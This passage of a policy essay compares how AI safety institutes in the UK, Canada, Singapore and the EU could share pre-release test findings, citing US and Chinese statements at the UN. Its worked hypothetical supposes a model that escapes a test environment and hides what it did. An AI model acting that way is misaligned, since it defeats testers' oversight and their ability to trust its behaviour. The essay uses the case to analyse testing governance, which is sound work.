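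The American government opposes new international bodies for AI but not testing itself. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that concerns about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". He also rejected using new global governance to constrain AI, and said the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits (Business Standard, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

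The administration's reasons are partly economic. It believes regulation slows development, and most of the companies a global body would regulate are American. Trump also objects to global regulation on principle. These concerns have some merit, since a slow international body could delay a useful model or leak an American company's secrets, and foreign governments might use safety rules to protect their own firms. But they apply less to a shared test method, which slows nobody down, or to a common timetable for institutes that already test models.

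China would be difficult too. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against forming cliques. Beijing would probably see a coalition of middle powers as a clique.

The companies are now more willing than the US government to support international testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common standards on testing, and OpenAI has joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo. This makes a standing access agreement more plausible than it was in 2024, provided that the US government doesn't ask the companies to stay out.

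### One finding and three requests

To see what the proposals would change, suppose an American developer lets UK AISI test a model three weeks before its release. The testers find that the model can escape a common type of test environment and hide what it did. Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office ask to see the finding, including the transcripts, and want to try the model themselves.

Today the developer would have to agree first. Only it can let the other three use the model, and it would probably insist on approving any release of transcripts. British ministers would also have a say, because a description of the escape could help attackers. Canada might receive a summary through Five Eyes channels, which Singapore doesn't have. The AI Office could question the developer directly, but might be told that the EU's rules don't yet cover a model nobody in Europe can buy.

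The American government has no formal role in this case, but it could block the finding's release by asking the developer to refuse. If the American institute had made the finding, the commerce secretary and possibly the White House would also have to approve its release.

| Whose consent | Today | Standing access agreement | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | For transcripts and for each institute's use of the model | Once, on signing | None, if national law makes testing compulsory |
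| British ministers | For any sensitive finding | Once, within agreed limits | Once, on joining |
| American government | None formally, but it can ask the developer to refuse | The same, unless it also signs | Essential, since it must join and change its law |

Under a standing agreement, UK AISI could send the transcripts to all three institutes the same day, and they could start their own tests while there was still time to delay the release. Canada and Singapore would gain the most, because they have no power to demand anything from the developer. The AI Office would find it easier to receive the finding than to share its own, since EU law restricts what it can pass to institutes that aren't regulators. The White House could still suspend the whole arrangement with one request.

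An international agency would remove the developer's veto, but only after the United States had joined and Congress had made testing compulsory. Even then, the three institutes might not get the transcripts. Belfield wants inspections that protect trade secrets, so the agency might tell its members only that the model had failed. Canada's testers would know they had a problem but would have to find the escape route themselves.
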